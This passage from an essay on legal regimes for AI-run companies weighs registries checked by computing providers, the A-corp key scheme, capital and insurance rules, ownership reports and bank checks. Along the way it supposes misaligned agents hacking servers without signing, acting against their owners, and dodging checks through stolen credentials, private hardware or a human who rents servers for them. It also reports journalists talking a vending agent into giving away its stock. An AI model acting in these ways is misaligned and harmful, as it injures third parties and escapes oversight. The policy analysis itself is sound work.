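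Participation would probably have to be compulsory. *How to Count AIs* gives several reasons to doubt that a voluntary system would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, so had no chance to check its registration. An agent may present false credentials, and some of its business partners may prefer not to know who is behind it.

Pearson would start by requiring providers of computing power, which every agent needs, to ask for credentials before they sell it. The idea draws on a comparison with maritime law by the economist Shruti Rajagopalan. A provider could refuse an unregistered agent just as a state can act against a ship without a flag. Broughel points out in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* that the requirement applies only to the businesses an agent has to deal with, not to the agent itself. This makes the rule more useful against a misaligned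 agent, because such an agent can ignore a law but still needs a computer to run.

Lawful customers would bear some of the burden. Software can pass for a person, so providers would probably check human customers too. Providers that feared liability might also turn away harmless agents with unusual paperwork. Pearson accepts that some providers won't comply and that agents could use private hardware or stolen credentials, so registration would mostly cover agents that were already fairly law-abiding. According to AI Frontiers, efforts to build such systems are at an early stage, and the infrastructure to identify, track and control today's agents does not exist.

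### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs*, by Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel, proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. The A-corp is meant to provide two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity links an act to a human, who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity identifies the agent itself, as a lasting unit with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision.

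They illustrate the need for thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are happy as long as one of them succeeds, the law has to punish them together. AI agents raise the same problem on a larger scale, because one agent may start seventeen copies of itself and consult several other models before it acts.

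The A-corp would provide thin identity through disclosure. Its owner would have to be an identifiable human, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record, so Ruth would remain the owner until the change was recorded. She would have limited liability but could still owe damages for her own carelessness.

The agents would sign for the A-corp with digital keys. Whoever holds the master key could do anything the A-corp may lawfully do, and could issue more limited keys to other agents, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. A supplier would check each signature against a public registry in a fraction of a second, using much the same technology that browsers use to verify websites. A valid signature would bind the A-corp, which could not then argue that its agent had exceeded its authority.

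Arbel, Salib and Goldstein want the law to eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for significant dealings, and to require businesses to check their credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for any resulting harm. Humans buying things for themselves would face no new checks. A lighter version would cover only risky fields, such as finance and health care.

The system seems better suited to contracts than to crimes. An agent that breaks into Omar's servers has no reason to sign the attack, and without a signature the A-corp has, in law, "done nothing". Omar's best chance would be to trace the attack to rented servers and find that the A-corp had signed the rental contract. A statute could help him by holding an A-corp responsible for whatever its computers do, even without a signature.

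### Would agents guard control of a company?

Thick identity relies on an argument about incentives, which runs as follows:

1. Whatever an agent's goals are, it needs money and computing power to pursue them.
2. The A-corp owns these resources, and only an agent with a key can use them.
3. If the keyholder gives full control to an agent with different goals, the newcomer can spend everything on those goals. It can also break the law, and a court will then take the A-corp's assets. The first agent has no legal remedy, because the law recognizes only the A-corp.
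4. The keyholder will therefore share full control only with agents that have the same goals, and give others narrow powers that it can withdraw.
5. As a result, the A-corp as a whole behaves like one agent with consistent goals, and the threat of losing its assets can deter it.

Some keyholders will misjudge other agents, or even their own goals. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein expect selection to eliminate A-corps with this problem, because an A-corp whose agents fight over its money will soon run out of it.

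The fourth step is the weakest. A keyholder deciding whether to share control doesn't need to be sure about the other agent, only to expect a gain on average. Suppose an A-corp has $50,000, and sharing full control would earn it another $10,000 if the second agent has the same goals but cost it everything if not. Let *m* be the chance that the goals differ. Sharing is worthwhile when

(1 − *m*) × $10,000 > *m* × $50,000

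which is true whenever *m* is below about 17 percent. That is a long way from the "extremely confident" keyholder in *How to Count AIs*.

The harm to outsiders makes this worse. If an agent with different goals would cause a $2 million loss, sharing control would benefit society only if *m* were below about 0.5 percent. The keyholder ignores most of that loss, because the A-corp can't lose more than it has. If the A-corp had $500,000 in assets, the keyholder's limit on *m* would fall to about 2 percent. The argument therefore works much better for a company with a lot of assets.

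Current agents may also be poor judges of whom to trust. *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded one of Andon Labs' vending agents to give away its inventory, and an agent like that might also be persuaded to give up a key. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein have built an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. It supports the idea that incentives can affect agents, but not the more specific claim that agents will guard control of a company.

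Selection would help only after the damage was done. It would remove A-corps that waste their own money but leave those that profit from harming other people. For example, if all of an A-corp's agents had the goal of stealing map data, its goals would be consistent and it could survive selection.

Pearson raises a related objection, the "incidence problem", which is the gap between what makes a decision and what is liable for it. A temporary combination of model, code and context makes the decision, but the A-corp pays the penalty. The penalty deters that combination only if it expects to need the A-corp's money later. The human owner can weaken the deterrent further by taking the profits as dividends, which leaves the agent with fewer resources however well it behaves. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein suggest that owners might pay agents a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the money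 on their own goals, but an owner would have good reason to refuse if those goals were harmful.

### Capital and insurance

A minimum capital rule would directly address the problem of companies having too little money. The state could refuse to form or renew a company that held less than, say, $250,000. Delaware's draft would do this but leaves the amount open. This would shut out someone like Ruth, who wanted to start a map business with $5,000. A minimum set too high would also send business elsewhere. Pearson compares it to an 80 percent capital requirement for US banks, which would move much of their lending to less regulated firms.

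A company that meets a capital requirement on paper may not have the money when a victim needs it. In 2008, banks that met the legal standard turned out to have large risks that the standard did not count. An agent could also move the money or promise it twice. Pearson also notices a paradox in requiring capital from an agent with no human behind it. Unless somebody lends it the money, the agent must have earned it by trading outside the system before registering.

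Insurance spreads the cost instead. Suppose Contour must carry $2 million in cover and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a loss that large. The insurer would expect to pay $20,000 a year and would charge somewhat more. That premium may be too much for a small map seller, but it is a fair measure of the risk the business imposes on everyone else.

Insurance also gives the company a reason to be careful. In the earlier example, a monthly human review cost $6,000 a year and cut the chance of a loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Without insurance, Contour can lose only $50,000, so the review saves it an average of $250 a year and isn't worth buying. With insurance, the review should lower the premium by about $10,000, which is more than it costs. The lower premium depends on the insurer knowing that the review takes place and how much it helps, which is why Werbach's registry could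 be useful.

Liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongs, and a court might well treat an agent's break-in as deliberate. A law would have to require insurers to pay anyway and set a high enough minimum for coverage. The taxi companies in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* carried the insurance the law required, but the injured pedestrian still needed somebody else to sue. Insurance would also remain vulnerable to the shared defects that Zucca describes.

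### Ownership reports and bank checks

The Treasury could bring back ownership reports for most small companies by withdrawing its 2025 exemption. Contour would have nobody to list, so the Treasury would need to treat an empty report as a warning and pass it to the state, which could close the company. Ruth would only have to fill in a short form, but so would millions of other small businesses. Omar would still not learn who was behind Contour unless Congress opened the records to people who hold unpaid judgments.

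Hoel and Aguirre suggest working through the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering. Updated standards could bar banks from serving companies that no human controls. National regulators would enforce the standards. Honest customers would have to answer more questions. The *Global Shell Games* experiment suggests that pressure on particular countries may achieve more than another general standard.

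Agents could use digital currency to get around the banks, but Pearson observes that even a currency they invented would be worthless to them unless they could exchange it for things like hardware and energy, which humans sell. The checks would have to extend to those sellers.

### The same $2 million loss under each rule

The table applies each rule to an agent-run company that has $50,000 and causes a $2 million loss. It assumes the company has complied, at least on paper. The capital row assumes the law required $250,000 in capital, and the insurance row assumes it required $2 million in cover.

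| Rule | Who is identified | Who pays | What stops the agent | Would it affect an agent acting against its owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolve companies with no members | Nobody new | The company, up to $50,000 | Nothing, since the software can outlast the company | Partly: the agent loses the company |
| A human with real control | The named human | The company, and the human if liable and able to pay | The human, if the off-switch works | Yes, while the human can still suspend it |
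| Voluntary agent registry | The supervisor | The company, plus any bond | Nothing outside the registry | No, it binds only those who comply |
| Registry that computing providers must check | The supervisor | The company, plus any bond | Providers cut off an agent that loses its registration | Yes, unless it finds other hardware or a false identity |
| A-corp | The human owner | The A-corp, and the owner if careless | A court can take the money and close the A-corp | Partly: it loses money and contracts, but can commit crimes without signing |
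| Minimum capital | Nobody new | The company, up to $250,000 | Nothing directly | Only if it can't move the money |
| Compulsory insurance | The policyholder | The insurer, if the policy covers the agent's act | The insurer can insist on an off-switch | The victim may still get paid, but the agent can ignore the insurer |
| Ownership reports | The owner, to the Treasury | The company, up to $50,000 | Nothing directly | No, they bind only those who comply |
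| Stricter bank checks | The owner and a manager, to the bank | The company, from a frozen account | The bank can freeze its money | Yes, for money in banks |

Only insurance would pay Omar in full, but it would not switch off the agent. A registry that computing providers must check could do that, but it would pay him nothing beyond any bond. Lawmakers could combine the two by requiring providers to ask for an agent's registration and proof of insurance. An uninsured agent would then have trouble renting a server, whatever its owner wanted. It might still pay a person to rent one, and that person would look like any other customer to the provider.
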